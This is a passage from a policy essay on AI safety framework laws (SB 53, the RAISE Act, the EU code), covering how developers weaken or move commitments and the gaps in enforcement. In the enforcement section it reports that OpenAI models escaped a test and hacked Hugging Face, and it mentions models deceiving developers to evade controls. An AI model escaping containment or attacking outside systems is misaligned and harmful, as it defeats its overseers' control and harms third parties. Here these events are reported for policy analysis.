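Developers can also get around the problem by keeping the promise out of the legal document, as Anthropic's record shows. In December 2025 the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remained a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. Anthropic wrote at the time that the law ensures that developers' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later it openly dropped the promise to pause from the voluntary policy and explained the change at length.

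If only the compliance document counts as the company's framework under SB 53, the law never protected that promise. But the voluntary policy arguably counts too, because California defines a framework by its contents, as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the compliance document once contained a similar promise. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts it, leaving only the fourth and its changelog.

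A reasonable argument for having two documents is that a company will set few ambitious goals if it risks a fine for each one it misses, and a separate voluntary policy lets it aim higher. Anthropic says in its policy that it wants to keep the policy focused on the most important measures and meet other legal requirements elsewhere. The drawback is that readers have to follow two documents and know which promises a court could enforce.

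At least one promise has moved from Anthropic's voluntary policy to its compliance document, where it is weaker but the attorney general can enforce it. In the older policy, Anthropic promised plans for security audits, including checks on a sample of controls and tests by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0 left these out. The compliance document now states more vaguely that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 didn't link the omission to this new statement.

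Anthropic also seems to decide on threshold changes in its voluntary policy first. It revised that policy on July 8, 2026, and 16 days later changed the compliance document's threshold for AI that automates research to match. A June update had also brought some of the document's terms into line with earlier revisions of the policy.

The law appears to have kept some subjects in Anthropic's compliance document that its voluntary policy dropped. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. The compliance document covered all of these when Anthropic introduced it, and its changelog lists no removal. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, so Anthropic could not easily drop them from that document.

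OpenAI has also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, dated May 2026. If more developers do this, the version of a framework written to comply with the law may last the longest and also be the least ambitious.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, and New York's law hasn't taken effect. No fine for breaking a framework seems to have become public. California's November suit against OpenAI over escaped agents doesn't by itself show that the framework requirement works, because the attorney general can also use older laws on business practices in such cases.

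The most obvious gap in SB 53 appeared in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The law did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A model can hack another company without triggering the duty to report, because the law defines only four kinds of reportable incident. Three involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

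State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that has just had an embarrassing accident may want to look responsible. It may also want its rivals to face the same reporting rules.

Another possible test case has received less attention. Zhu found 44 material changes in the framework that xAI published on June 30, 2026, of which 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Zhu found no explanation for any of them, though SB 53 requires a justification for a material modification. This doesn't prove a violation, because the law doesn't define "material modification" and xAI may have given its reasons somewhere that Zhu didn't find. But a regulator checking compliance would have good reason to ask xAI for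 its justifications.

Outsiders will learn fairly little from official reports. Developers' incident reports are confidential, and California's yearly summaries, which begin in January 2027, must not identify the companies involved. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting such laws into practice, finds that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports, and that it needs better ways to test what companies tell it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on news reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. The nuclear industry's regulator, by contrast, had an inspector at every operating plant.

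### How secure the laws are

One act of Congress could override all the state laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so an agency that buys AI models might be able to weaken it without a vote in Congress.

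A court could limit the laws too. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that proposals like these risk violating the Constitution by burdening business in other states. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and wrote before either law was final. New York's amended law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, which may help it in court. California's law has no such express limit.

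Other states have nevertheless followed. Illinois now has such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development with what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits".

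The federal government has meanwhile built a testing arrangement with much less basis in law. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary system giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. The withdrawal is the clearest case of an American authority keeping a frontier model off the market, and it had nothing to do with framework laws. A president can end such an arrangement as quickly as it began, and companies could just as quickly drop practices they adopted only to satisfy it.

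Bills in Congress would provide a firmer basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Under either, it would matter less if a company deleted its promise to pause, because someone outside the company could stop a release. None of the three had become law by early December, and none would override stronger state laws.

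European enforcement began in 2026 for new models, but models already on the market have until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. That proposal did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model developers, but it shows that the act's dates can change.

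If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, many frameworks might shrink or disappear over the next few years. The number of frameworks would then have risen and fallen like a management fashion, but the fall would have come from the loss of a legal requirement. Developers that sell in Europe would still have a reason to keep theirs, much as American compliance departments lasted partly because several authorities wanted them.

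Equal opportunity programs survived cuts in enforcement in the 1980s, when employees could still sue under the Civil Rights Act. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, only the state attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework, and New York's law rules out private lawsuits. Either law's framework requirement could have little force if a single official lost interest in enforcing it.

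### Does mandatory paperwork make AI safer?

Opponents expect these laws to produce documents without improving safety. Perault and Ramaswamy object to complex and costly administrative processes. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* adds that detailed reports could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. Both state laws let developers redact such information if they explain why, so the risk of exposure seems manageable. The cost of compliance also falls mostly on companies with large revenues.

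A more serious problem is that the state laws punish a company for breaking its promises but don't require it to promise very much, so a vague framework is the safest one legally. Microsoft's 2026 revision may be an early example of a company reducing its commitments to the legal minimum. Its changelog describes the switch from half-yearly to yearly discussions of the framework as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

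Supporters reply that a published framework gives outsiders something to enforce. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public accountability. Before the law, a developer that ignored its framework risked mainly its reputation. Now employees can report the violation, and the attorney general can cite the framework in court. This is an improvement, but it depends on someone noticing the violation and on the framework being specific enough for a violation to be clear.

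The laws will probably keep companies' safety frameworks in place for as long as the laws last, and make it harder to drop whole subjects from the frameworks. They do much less to preserve any particular promise. The audit requirement that New York removed would have helped, because an outside auditor would have checked each year whether each company was following its framework.

Zhu proposes a less burdensome addition, requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. The code's signatories already send the AI Office each new version of their frameworks, so the office could start compiling such lists without a new law.
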